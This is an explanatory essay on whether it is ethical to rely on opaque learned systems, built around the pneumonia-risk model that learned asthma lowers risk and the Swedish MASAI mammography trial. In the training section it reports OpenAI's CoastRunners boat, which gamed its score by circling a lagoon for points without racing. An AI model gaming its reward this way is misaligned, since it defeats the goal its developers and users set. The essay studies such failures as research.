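# Relying on learned systems whose reasoning is not understood

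## How learned systems find their own solutions, and why they are opaque

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on data or by trial and error, not from rules that a person wrote. Hospitals use such systems to read scans, banks use them to score credit applicants, public agencies use them to pick out welfare claims for investigation, and chatbots run on them. Many perform well, but the people who build one can seldom say precisely how it reaches a given result, and the people who use it or live with its decisions usually know even less. Whether it is ethical to rely on such a system for a decision that matters to someone depends partly on how well anyone has checked it and partly on what that person is owed. Both depend on exactly what people do not know about the system, and they do not know it because of how training works.

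### Training

In ordinary programming, a person writes the method. A programmer at a bank might write a rule that refuses any applicant with three missed payments in the past year, and anyone who can read the code can find that rule and object to it. In machine learning, the developers instead choose an objective, which is a numerical score of how well the system is doing, and the data or simulated environment in which it will be scored. They also choose the form of the model, which is in effect a very long formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters. A program called an optimiser then sets the parameters.

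It does so by small corrections. Suppose the bank holds records of 100,000 past loans, each with a label saying whether the borrower repaid. The parameters start at random values, so the first predictions are worthless. The optimiser compares a batch of predictions with the labels, calculates for each parameter whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. Then it takes the next batch. In symbols, for a model *f* with parameters *θ*, the optimiser looks for values of *θ* that make the average error

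(1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>), *y*<sub>i</sub>)

as small as possible. Here *n* is the number of loans, *x*<sub>i</sub> is what the bank recorded about borrower *i*, *y*<sub>i</sub> is what became of the loan, and ℓ measures how far the prediction missed. Nothing in the expression mentions missed payments or any other ground for refusing anybody. Any combination of inputs that brings the average down will serve, including one that holds in the records and would be dangerous as a guide to action, as when a hospital model learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

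Learning from labelled examples in this way is called supervised learning. A person can still read a small formula and see what the optimiser arrived at. Most recent systems are neural networks, whose parameters set the strength of connections between layers of simple calculating units, and trying to read these soon becomes hopeless. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the company's Claude models acquire strategies for solving problems during training. These strategies are spread over the billions of computations behind every word of output, and they "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

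Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, does not use labels. The system acts in an environment, its actions earn a reward, and the optimiser makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go with winning as its target and no feedback on individual moves. Training without labels leaves more room for the system to find methods that nobody had in mind.

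OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early and harmless example, a system trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim of the game is to finish the course quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. OpenAI's researchers trained the system only on its score, assuming that this would reflect how well it raced. The trained boat instead circled in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course, yet scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

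OpenAI could see what had gone wrong because the boat was on a screen and people know what a race looks like. Nobody can watch a loan-scoring model in the same way. If it has learned a similar shortcut, its scores will still look plausible, and someone will have to think of the right test to find the problem.

### What opacity means

The usual definition of opacity comes from the philosophy of science. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements at that time, roughly those that bear on whether its result deserves belief. A scoring formula can therefore be opaque to the applicant and clear to the bank's analyst, and a process that nobody understands today may be understood after further study. Humphreys used a stronger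 term, essential opacity, for processes that a given kind of being could never know in full. He thought most of computational science was essentially opaque to humans, because its calculations are too fast and too numerous for any person or team to go through.

His subject was computer simulation, where scientists generally write the underlying equations or rules themselves. Learned systems are more opaque because nobody decided what each parameter of a neural network should stand for, although an engineer can print them all out.

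Taken strictly, the definition also covers too much, since hardly anyone knows every relevant element of anything, including how a doctor reaches a judgement. Later definitions are easier to use. Durán and Formanek, in a version that Müller prefers, tie opacity to justification, so that a process is opaque to people who lack access to the steps that would justify its result. Beisbart treats opacity as a matter of degree, measured by how hard it is for humans to know and understand why a method produces its outcomes. A working definition that draws on both is that a process is opaque when the people concerned do not know the elements of it that matter for judging its result.

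### Secrecy, lack of training and complexity

In the June 2026 essay *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone distinguishes three reasons people can be in that condition: the organisation may be withholding the information, the reader may lack the training to follow it, or the model may be too complex for anyone to follow. How much disclosure helps depends on the reason.

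Disclosure fully solves the problem of secrecy. Cofone gives the example of nH Predict, a tool that a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used to forecast how long elderly patients would need rehabilitation and nursing after an acute illness. The company said the tool supported care staff, but the news outlet STAT found that managers had set those staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1 percent of the forecast. A Senate investigation found that the insurer's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the system went live. According to a lawsuit, about nine in ten of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but fewer than one patient in 500 appealed. These figures do not give the tool's error rate, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. A regulator could still have used them to decide what to investigate, without understanding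 the model. UnitedHealth resisted disclosure for years. In March 2026, a federal court in Minnesota ordered it to produce internal policies, staff training materials and other records.

Organisations that refuse disclosure tend to say that people would game the system or that competitors would copy it. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) find that both arguments apply in fewer cases than they seem to. Gaming is possible only when people can easily change a trait that raises their score without making them more eligible. An applicant who raises her credit score by paying her bills on time is not gaming the system, because she has become a better risk. Copying is less of a concern when a public agency commissions a system, because the contract has normally paid for development and the developer does not need secrecy to recover the cost. They allow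 that an off-the-shelf commercial product may deserve some protection. Even then, an organisation can publish some facts and show others only to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

When readers lack the training to understand a system, disclosure is necessary but not enough. Most people whom a bank has turned down, and most of their lawyers, cannot interpret a table of coefficients. They need an expert who works for them. The official who oversees the decision also needs one, and without that help may defer to the vendor on technical points.

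Opacity caused by complexity is hard to remove, because an organisation can publish everything about a system and still leave its reasoning unexplained. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A model may be opaque in practice because it has too many connections for anyone to trace, or because its developers retrain it every few weeks and each version is obsolete before a review ends. It is opaque in principle if its internal layers have no meaning that a human could identify. Wood and Rebera think that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways. This is a strong claim, and the part about opacity in principle is as much a prediction about future research as a finding. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, supports the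 more modest claim that some of the opacity in machine learning does not come from any shortcoming of the people studying it, so better education would not remove it.

Developers can still disclose a good deal about such systems. People choose the objective, the training data and the form of the model, so they can report these choices. Cofone and Strandburg add that applicants cannot game them, since only the designer can change them. Developers can also publish error rates and test results for a model that nobody can read. They decide how complex a model is, and therefore how opaque, when they pick a vast network over a short formula.

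### Levels of understanding

Someone who claims to understand a learned system may know how the developers trained it, including the objective, the data, the form of the model, and the procedure. They may know how the finished system works in general, meaning which features of a case it responds to and how it combines them. Or they may know why it gave one particular output.

Understanding a system at one level does not mean understanding it at the others. OpenAI's researchers knew everything about how they had trained the boat but did not expect what it did in the lagoon. A bank may know that its model weighs missed payments heavily and still not know why it refused an applicant who never missed one. Conversely, a correct explanation of that refusal would be little help in predicting how the model will treat the next thousand people. A person can understand all the levels together only with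 an interpretable model, one simple enough that a person can read how it turns inputs into an output. With a ten-line scorecard, for example, a person can read the lines to see how the system works in general and add up the points to see why a particular applicant failed.

Even a causal explanation may not be what the applicant was asking for. Müller observes that people who ask why a system refused them want a justification in terms of reasons, which a causal account does not provide. "The model deducted forty points for your postcode" could explain a refusal completely and truthfully without justifying it.

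### Four positions on reliance

On the reliability view, well-tested accuracy can justify relying on a system without understanding its reasoning. Philosophers have long argued over whether the user of a scientific instrument must know what happens between input and output. On this view, the user doesn't need to know if the instrument has a good enough record. The view's weakness is distribution shift, a difference between the cases used to test a system and those that arise in use.

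Others hold that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models, so that someone can read the model's rules and find a bad one before it does harm. These models may be less accurate because they are simpler, but Cofone and Strandburg say that the loss of accuracy varies and may often be small.

A different objection is that people affected by a decision are owed reasons even if the system is accurate. When a bank refuses an applicant, its low error rate over thousands of others gives that person nothing to answer or correct. European data protection law includes a right to such an explanation, though its extent is disputed.

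Whether to rely on an opaque system may depend on its role. Wood and Rebera imagine an opaque recogniser that wrongly flags an unarmed man as a threat. If it advises a guard, the guard checks the video and sees no weapon, but inside an autonomous weapon the same error can kill the man. The guard is a safeguard only if he checks, and he may not, because people tend to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong (automation bias).

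Some of this disagreement is about facts. If a readable model predicts as well as an opaque one, people who judge models by reliability have no reason to object to it, and the disagreement ends. If it predicts worse, someone has to decide how many additional errors to accept in exchange for being able to read it, and in medicine those errors are missed illnesses. The demand for reasons does not depend on error rates. However, Müller concedes that humans are not very good at justifying their own decisions, and that some philosophers see a double standard in asking more of machines. He answers that the demand has always varied with the stakes, and that people in court and in safety-critical work already have to meet strict, codified versions of it.

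Five questions bring the dispute down to a particular system.

- What had the system learned? The developers' intentions do not settle this. The objective they gave the optimiser is a better place to begin, and Cofone's example shows why: a model that predicts what patients will cost is not predicting what care they need.
- How would an error show? Some errors are as visible as a burning boat. Others surface only if somebody keeps records of outcomes, or if the people harmed have the means to appeal.
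- What evidence supported reliance? That includes who ran the tests, on which cases, how the errors fell across different groups, and whether anyone went on checking once the system was in use.
- What was owed, and to whom? A patient, a defendant and a regulator have different claims. For the person affected, much hangs on contestability, the ability to find and use grounds for overturning a decision.
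- What could outsiders inspect? Auditability is the condition in which an independent party can get the access and records needed to check a system and its decisions. If the organisation refuses some of that access, it should be able to say what harm this particular disclosure would do.

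## A pneumonia risk model that learned that asthma lowers risk

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to identify as many pneumonia patients as possible who could safely recover at home, where care was cheaper and most people were more comfortable. They planned to train a model to predict each patient's chance of dying, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate model was a neural network, but the team decided not to use it on patients because a simpler model trained on the same kind of records had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

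### The asthma rule

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight ways of building such a model. They used the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in the late 1980s. Each record gave 46 facts from the start of the stay, such as age, blood pressure, X-ray findings and whether the patient had asthma. It also gave whether the patient had died in hospital, as about 11 percent did. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The neural network had only about 600 parameters, tiny by today's standards, but the researchers already saw a weakness in it, because people could not easily inspect what it had learned or add medical knowledge to it.

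Another of the eight methods, described in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995), searched the records for if-then rules that anyone could read. One rule classed patients under 23 with enough oxygen in their blood as low risk, and another classed patients with very low blood pressure as high risk. The clinicians wanted a death rate of about 1 percent in the low-risk group, so the researchers set the program to weight a death in that group 30 times as heavily as a needless high-risk label. The program then put 35 percent of the test patients, 1,521 people, in the low-risk group, and 15 of them died.

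The asthma rule came from this rule-learning work. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team found the rule one night and asked the doctors about it at the next project meeting. The doctors said the pattern was probably real. They regarded asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals would have admitted most of these patients at once, some of them straight to intensive care. People with asthma also tend to watch their breathing and probably seek help sooner. The doctors thought fast, aggressive treatment had pushed asthma patients' death rate below that of other patients. Their explanation is likely and fits how hospitals treat asthma, but it was not based on measurements.

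So the rule described patients who had received hospital care reasonably well, but it would be dangerous to use it to decide who should receive that care. A hospital that did so would send people with asthma home without the treatment that had kept earlier patients with asthma alive.

The team was sure that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected this, for example by retraining the network without the asthma patients or without the asthma column. But Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the team worried about what else the network might have learned. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive unusually aggressive care, which could have led the network to associate pregnancy with lower risk. The rule learner had exposed the asthma pattern, but nobody could be sure that it would expose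 any others.

They chose logistic regression, which multiplies each fact about the patient by a weight and adds up the results. The model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but a person could see the negative weight on asthma and change it to zero or a positive number.

### The accuracy the team gave up

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of a risk model by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, a model can have a high AUC and still underestimate everyone's risk.

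Caruana and colleagues report an AUC of 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression on one pneumonia dataset. The fuller results suggest that using a readable model sacrificed less accuracy than this gap would indicate. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) covers 2,287 patients at five institutions, some of whom had stayed at home. Its models predicted death within 30 days, severe complications or certain emergency admissions to intensive care. With all 1,601 training patients, the best network reached 0.863 and logistic regression 0.774. However, logistic regression had scored 0.829 with only 800 training patients, and the researchers suspected that their way of selecting variables had caused the drop. The readable rule learner scored 0.851, which was not significantly worse than the network.

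On the older hospital records the gap was even smaller, about 0.02. The 1997 comparison measured the death rate among patients each model predicted would survive, rather than AUC, and all eight models came within one percentage point of each other. Cooper and colleagues estimated that a later study would need, on average, about 450,000 patients to tell logistic regression apart from each of the other models.

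### A model that can be read and edited

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 hospital records with a newer kind of interpretable model, the generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M. Its form is

*g*(E[*y*]) = *β*<sub>0</sub> + Σ *f*<sub>j</sub>(*x*<sub>j</sub>) + Σ *f*<sub>ij</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>, *x*<sub>j</sub>)

*y* is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise, so E[*y*] is the probability of death. *g* converts that probability into log odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of dying to the chance of surviving, so that the model's terms can be added. *β*<sub>0</sub> is a baseline for every patient. Each *f*<sub>j</sub> is a curve for a single fact, such as age, and each *f*<sub>ij</sub> is a grid of values for two facts together, such as age and cancer.

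Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. In a GA2M, the optimiser can bend the curves to fit the data. The curve for age, for example, stays flat up to 50 and then climbs. The training procedure fits the single-fact curves first, then searches for pairs of facts that would explain the remaining errors and keeps the most useful ones. The pneumonia model has 46 curves and 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. A person can print all 56 as graphs and look through them.

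To find a patient's risk, one reads a value off each graph and adds them up. The table shows the sum for an 86-year-old with a very high fever and a history of asthma. The values for the baseline, age and fever come from the published model. The asthma value is invented to show the arithmetic, and the other terms are set to zero for simplicity.

| Term | Contribution to log odds |
|---|---|
| Baseline (about one patient in ten dies) | −2.20 |
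| Age 86 | +0.35 |
| Temperature above 41.5°C | +1.00 |
| Asthma (invented value) | −0.30 |
| All other terms | 0.00 |
| Total | −1.15 |

The formula 1/(1 + e<sup>−total</sup>) turns the total back into a probability, here 24 percent. A doctor who looks at the asthma graph can see that it slopes the wrong way. She can delete the asthma term, which raises this patient's risk to 30 percent, or redraw the graph so that asthma adds 0.30, which raises it to 37 percent. Deleting a term does not shift the average prediction, because the developers centre every graph so that its values average zero across the training patients.

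Dropping the asthma column before training would be a worse fix than editing the asthma graph. Asthma is correlated with other features in the records, such as wheezing, so if the column is removed, training can shift some of its effect to the graphs for those features, where it is harder to spot. The weakness of editing is that whoever redraws the graph has to choose the new value by medical judgement, because the records contain hardly any information about people with asthma who went without hospital care.

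The graphs also showed patterns that the 1990s team had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, and Caruana later added heart disease to the list. He and his colleagues suspect the same cause as with asthma: these patients are already under a doctor's care, and hospitals take their symptoms seriously. The odd shape of the heart rate graph led the researchers to discover that the database recorded every rate between 40 and 120 as zero, the same value it used for a missing measurement. The 1990s team had a readable rule set and a readable regression but still did not notice the pattern for chest pain. A readable model helps only if someone with enough medical knowledge to recognize unexpected patterns reads all of it.

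### Whether readable models cost accuracy

The best-known argument for requiring models like this one is computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019). Rudin thinks that when the data consist of meaningful, well-prepared facts, developers usually don't have to sacrifice accuracy for readability, though many assume they do. On a typical dataset of that kind, so many different models predict about equally well that at least one of them is likely to be simple.

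She also rejects the usual compromise of keeping the opaque model and adding a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards. If the explanation matched the model everywhere, nobody would need the original model, so it must differ somewhere, and it misleads where it does. She proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable one performs as well. The effect of this rule depends on how often an interpretable model does perform as well.

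The 2015 results support her. This is how the models of Caruana and colleagues scored on pneumonia deaths and on a second task, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days of going home:

| Model | AUC, pneumonia | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
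| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

Random forests and boosted trees combine so many small decision trees that nobody can follow the result. The GA2M beat both on pneumonia and nearly tied with the boosted trees on readmission. The table doesn't include a neural network, but the earlier network beat logistic regression by about 0.02, which would put it at roughly 0.86, level with the GA2M.

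The readmission model also shows how models become harder to read as they grow. It used 3,956 facts about each patient and had 4,456 terms. For one patient it predicted a 93 percent chance of readmission, and the researchers listed the six terms that raised the risk most, four of which counted recent or past hospital stays. Together, those six account for less than a third of the difference between the baseline and that patient's score. The rest is spread over other terms, each of them readable, but no doctor would have time to go through them all.

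More recent studies give mixed evidence on whether readable models can match opaque ones on tabular data, meaning data in rows and named columns. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, tested seven kinds of additive model against seven standard machine-learning methods on twenty tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off. In the same year Hollmann and colleagues, in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, presented TabPFN, a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables. It outperformed carefully tuned boosted trees on datasets of up to 10,000 rows, about the size of the pneumonia training set. Boosted trees had been the usual opaque competitor, so a readable model that matches them may no longer match the best model available. Rudin's premise still looks sound for many tables, but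 a developer has to check it for each one.

The premise is much weaker for images and text. An additive model is readable because each of its inputs means something. A doctor can learn a good deal from a graph of risk against age, but nothing from a graph of risk against the brightness of one pixel, since that pixel may show a tumour in one scan and empty background in the next. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a new picture with stored examples and show the user which ones matched, but a neural network still determines what counts as a match. A simple formula based on word counts can sort some documents quite well, but no readable formula comes close to a large language model at summarising a patient's notes. Rudin's rule applies only where an interpretable model performs as well, so it does not forbid opaque models for such tasks.

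Small losses of accuracy can matter even on tabular data, because a hospital that accepts them in exchange for a readable model could waste money and perhaps lives. Cooper and colleagues estimated in 2005 that each percentage-point fall in the share of emergency pneumonia patients admitted to hospital would save the United States about $89 million a year. If doctors followed the neural network, admissions would fall by almost 17 points, saving nearly $1.5 billion a year. But the estimate assumes that the patients the network would send home would have done as well there as they did in hospital, and the asthma pattern is a case where that assumption fails. Some of an opaque model's advantage in accuracy on such data may even come from predicting the effects of treatment very precisely, which doesn't help doctors decide whom to treat.

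### Whether the model was wrong

The philosopher Alex John London denies that the asthma case shows a need for interpretable models. The records showed what happened to patients under normal medical care, and with that care, people with asthma did die less often. The model therefore correctly predicted who would die if hospitals went on as before. A hospital could have used it to find groups who were still dying despite standard treatment and might need more. London thinks the mistake was using the model to decide who needed treatment, because the data contained little information about that. He proposes working out which decisions a dataset can support, testing the model on exactly those decisions, and forbidding other uses.

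Caruana agrees with much of this. He points out that an insurer deciding how much money to set aside for patients' care should keep the asthma pattern because it improves the forecast, even though the same model can be wrong for an emergency department. The two men disagree about how to find out whether a model suits its use. Caruana wants people to read the model before they use it. London fears that reading it will make them overconfident, since a graph of risk against age seems to show what causes the risk. The 2015 paper lends that fear some support. Its pneumonia graph jumps at ages 67 and 86, and the researchers wonder whether retirement, insurance or doctors' attitudes to the very old might be responsible, though they warn that the jumps may be accidents of the data.

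London's diagnosis is right, and the Pittsburgh researchers had made it themselves. Ambrosino and colleagues wrote in 1995 that a model trained only on hospital patients learns to predict death in hospital, and that using it to send people home assumes they would do no worse there. This warning did not identify which patients the assumption would hurt, which the team learned from a readable rule. In this case, they needed both to know the limits of the data and to read the model.

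London adds that with fuller records of treatment, even a simple system would have learned how dangerous asthma is without intensive care. That would be true only if enough patients with asthma had gone without intensive care. If doctors admitted nearly all of them, the few who stayed at home would mostly have been the mildest cases, and asthma would have looked harmless among them too.

### What testing would have found

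The standard test could not have caught the error. The 4,352 test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients and had received the same kind of care, so those with asthma also survived more often. The model would also have scored well on a separate test of only the asthma patients. Correcting the asthma term would probably have lowered the model's measured accuracy.

Testing on patients treated at home as well as in hospital is somewhat more informative. In the 2005 study, the network would have sent home 394 of the 686 test patients, and only five of them had a dire outcome, the same number as among the 280 whom doctors had sent home. These figures don't establish that the network's policy is safer, because 132 of the 394 had been in hospital, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how they would have fared without it. If some of the 132 had asthma, their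 good results are no evidence that they could have stayed at home.

The researchers might have been able to test the opaque network in a different way, by changing asthma from no to yes in a patient's record and checking whether the predicted risk rose or fell. With 46 facts per patient, they could have done this for each one and shown the results to a doctor. The results may differ between patients, because a network can combine facts in complicated ways, and a scan with a million pixels has no similar list of facts to test. For a small table, though, this method provides much of what a readable model offers. Like the rule learner, it still requires a person who knows that asthma is dangerous.

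The most direct evidence would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to hospital or home, which would show how hospital care affects people with asthma. Cooper and colleagues ruled this out in 1997 as unethical, because some severely ill people would be sent home when any doctor would have admitted them. They suggested randomising doctors instead, giving the model's advice to some but not others, and comparing how their patients did. Such a trial measures what happens when people use the model, including when a doctor ignores a low score for a patient with asthma. It could also miss the model's error. Asthma patients might be too few to affect the overall death rate, or gains among other patients might hide their losses, unless the researchers had planned to count them separately. If the doctors did follow the advice, the trial would reveal the mistake only after some asthma patients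 had been harmed at home.

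## Breast cancer screening tested in a randomised trial

The pneumonia network was never tested in a trial, but a neural network that reads breast X-rays was tested in a very large one, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in southern Sweden randomly split 105,934 women who came for breast screening into two equal groups. In one group, two radiologists read the images, as usual. In the other, the network scored the images first, and the score determined whether one radiologist or two would read them. The researchers then followed the women for two years to find cancers that the screening had missed. The network gave no reasons for its scores, so the trial is a good test of how far measured results alone can justify relying on an opaque system.

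### How the screening worked

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, because the second catches some cancers that the first misses, about 0.44 per 1,000 women by one estimate. Many countries do not have enough breast radiologists to keep doing this. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) described a way to reserve the second reading for the women most likely to need it, and gave results for the first 80,033 participants in a randomised trial.

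The network was Transpara version 1.7.0, a commercial product of the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. Its developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. They had biopsy results for more than 10,000 cancers and also marked where earlier mammograms showed a cancer that radiologists had overlooked. Unlike the deaths in the pneumonia records, a biopsy result does not depend on how well the hospital treated the patient.

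Each examination went through these steps:

1. A radiographer took two views of each breast. The hospital's image archive then assigned the examination to a group at random, without telling the woman or the radiographer which one.
2. In the AI group, the software scored each suspicious region. According to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, it turns the highest of these scores into a score from 1 to 10 for the whole examination, on a scale that puts about a tenth of examinations at each level.
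3. Examinations with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those with a score of 10 went to two.
4. The radiologists could see the score. They read the images unaided first, and for scores of 8 to 10 they then looked at marks that the software had placed on suspicious spots.
5. A radiologist decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. Doubtful cases could go to a meeting of two radiologists.

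The marks showed radiologists where to look, but not what the network had responded to there. The software did not process the control group's images.

The interim results show how well the scores sorted the women in the AI group:

| Score | Reading | Women | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One radiologist, no marks | 30,464 | 6 |
| 8–9 | One radiologist, with marks | 6,351 | 30 |
| 10 | Two radiologists, with marks | 2,875 | 208 |

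The software failed to score another 306 women, who got the usual double reading. Radiologists found cancer in one in 14 women with a score of 10, and in about one in 5,000 women with scores of 1 to 7. They carried out 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44.3 percent fewer than the 83,231 in the control group.

### Fewer readings without more missed cancers

Finding more cancers at screening does not prove that screening has improved, since some might never have caused harm. The researchers therefore chose interval cancers as their main outcome. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next appointment, or within two years of the last one. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening.

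Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* in January 2026. The cancer counts in this table come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which carries the journal's press text.

| Outcome | AI group | Control group |
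|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method was not worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. That margin was 20 percent more interval cancers, a ratio of 1.2 between the groups. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true ratios that fit the data) from 0.65 to 1.18. The method passed because the top of that range is just below 1.2.

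The range also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI support prevents interval cancers. The 12 percent reduction claimed in the press text could easily be due to chance. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a plausible range from 0.70 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support to 0.28 more.

The choice of margin was also an ethical judgement. Lång and colleagues weighed interval cancers against the radiologists' workload, and other people might have chosen a different margin. At the control group's rate, a 20 percent increase would mean about one additional interval cancer for every 2,800 women, which is the harm the researchers were prepared to risk in exchange for fewer readings.

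Sensitivity is the share of cancers found at screening rather than later, as interval cancers. Its rise from 73.8 to 80.5 percent is statistically significant, but most of it comes from finding more cancers at screening, not from having fewer interval cancers. Because the researchers assigned women at random, the two groups should have contained about the same number of cancers. Yet radiologists in the AI group found 76 more at screening, and the group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the 76 would probably not have been diagnosed within two years without the AI. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4 percent.

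Some of those additional cancers would have become dangerous, and finding them early may have saved lives. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning that they would never have troubled the patient. The interim figures gave some reason for concern about overdiagnosis, because 60 in situ cancers (which have not spread into surrounding tissue) were found in the AI group and 38 in the control group. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, takes the hopeful view, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Lång and colleagues say later screening rounds will have to show whether finding small invasive cancers leads to fewer dangerous ones.

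Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared, was the same in both groups. The researchers did not measure deaths from breast cancer, results over several screening rounds, or the time radiologists actually saved. They did not record race or ethnicity.

### The argument that good results are enough

Alex John London, the philosopher who defended the pneumonia model's predictions about asthma, also argues more generally for relying on opaque systems in medicine. Structural engineers understand the forces on a bridge well enough to explain why it will stand. Doctors often lack that kind of knowledge. They prescribed aspirin for pain for almost a century before anyone knew how it worked, and have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. They were right to prescribe both drugs because there was good evidence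 that they worked.

London thinks confidence in explanations has also hurt people. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because, in theory, removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was wrong. Another theory led doctors to treat advanced breast cancer with high-dose chemotherapy and bone marrow transplants, which also failed. Researchers had hoped beta-carotene would prevent lung cancer, but in a trial, the people who took it developed more lung cancer and died at a higher rate. In each case, someone could have given the patient a sensible reason for a harmful treatment. London concludes that a blanket preference for simpler models, without evidence that patients gain from it, is "simply a lethal prejudice".

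As in the asthma case, he would still limit each system to the task its developers have tested. He also wants them to test it on data from the varied places where hospitals will use it, compare it with normal care in a trial that measures something patients care about, and keep checking it afterwards. MASAI compares the system with normal care unusually well, but it cannot provide the variety he wants because radiologists at a single hospital unit read all the images.

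Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, add a theory of why such evidence justifies belief. They call it computational reliabilism, and Durán had first worked it out with Formanek for computer simulations. It holds that doctors are justified in believing a system's output if the output comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. To tell a reliable process from one that has merely been lucky, they use four indicators:

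- Verification and validation: developers compare the system's output with known solutions and with real observations.
- Robustness analysis: they check whether a result reflects the core of the model or an accident of how they built it.
- A history of implementations, failures as well as successes.
- The judgement of experts in the field.

In earlier studies on stored images, Transpara gave a score of 10 to 87 to 90 percent of the cancers found at screening. Older detection software, which also placed marks on mammograms, had a more mixed record. Clinics used it for years, but it increased false alarms, and one study found 34 percent more in situ cancers with no matching rise in invasive ones. Lång and colleagues say that its use in screening could not be justified in the end. That record made a trial of the new software worthwhile.

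Durán and Jongsma doubt that a separate explanation tool would provide better grounds for trust. If a second program produces a heatmap to explain the first, the doctor needs some reason to believe the heatmap, and the second program may be just as opaque. This seems right, although they are not quite consistent about transparency. They say their theory does not require it, but later call it necessary, though insufficient, for establishing reliability.

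A reliable output can inform a decision but does not settle what to do. Suppose a system correctly detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects, and both are putting safety first. In breast cancer screening, someone similarly has to decide which scores should prompt a second reading and how many false alarms are acceptable, however accurate the network is.

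### Other clinics, other women and later versions

Distribution shift is the most serious objection to London's comparison with drugs. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule everywhere, but a network's output depends on the images it receives, which vary with the X-ray machine, the clinic and the women who attend.

Earlier research in medical imaging supports this worry. In 2018, Zech and colleagues studied networks that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays from several hospital systems. Their network could almost always identify which system an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was much more common in one of the systems, so the source of the image helped predict the diagnosis even though it had nothing to do with the patient's lungs. The networks often performed worse on images from hospitals outside their training data.

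Testing Transpara in ordinary use offers some protection, because the results would probably have been poor if it had depended on a clue missing from Swedish images. But all the images came from one model of GE mammography machine, and a network could depend on some feature of that machine without anyone noticing until a clinic bought a different model. The trial therefore gives weaker evidence about other places and equipment.

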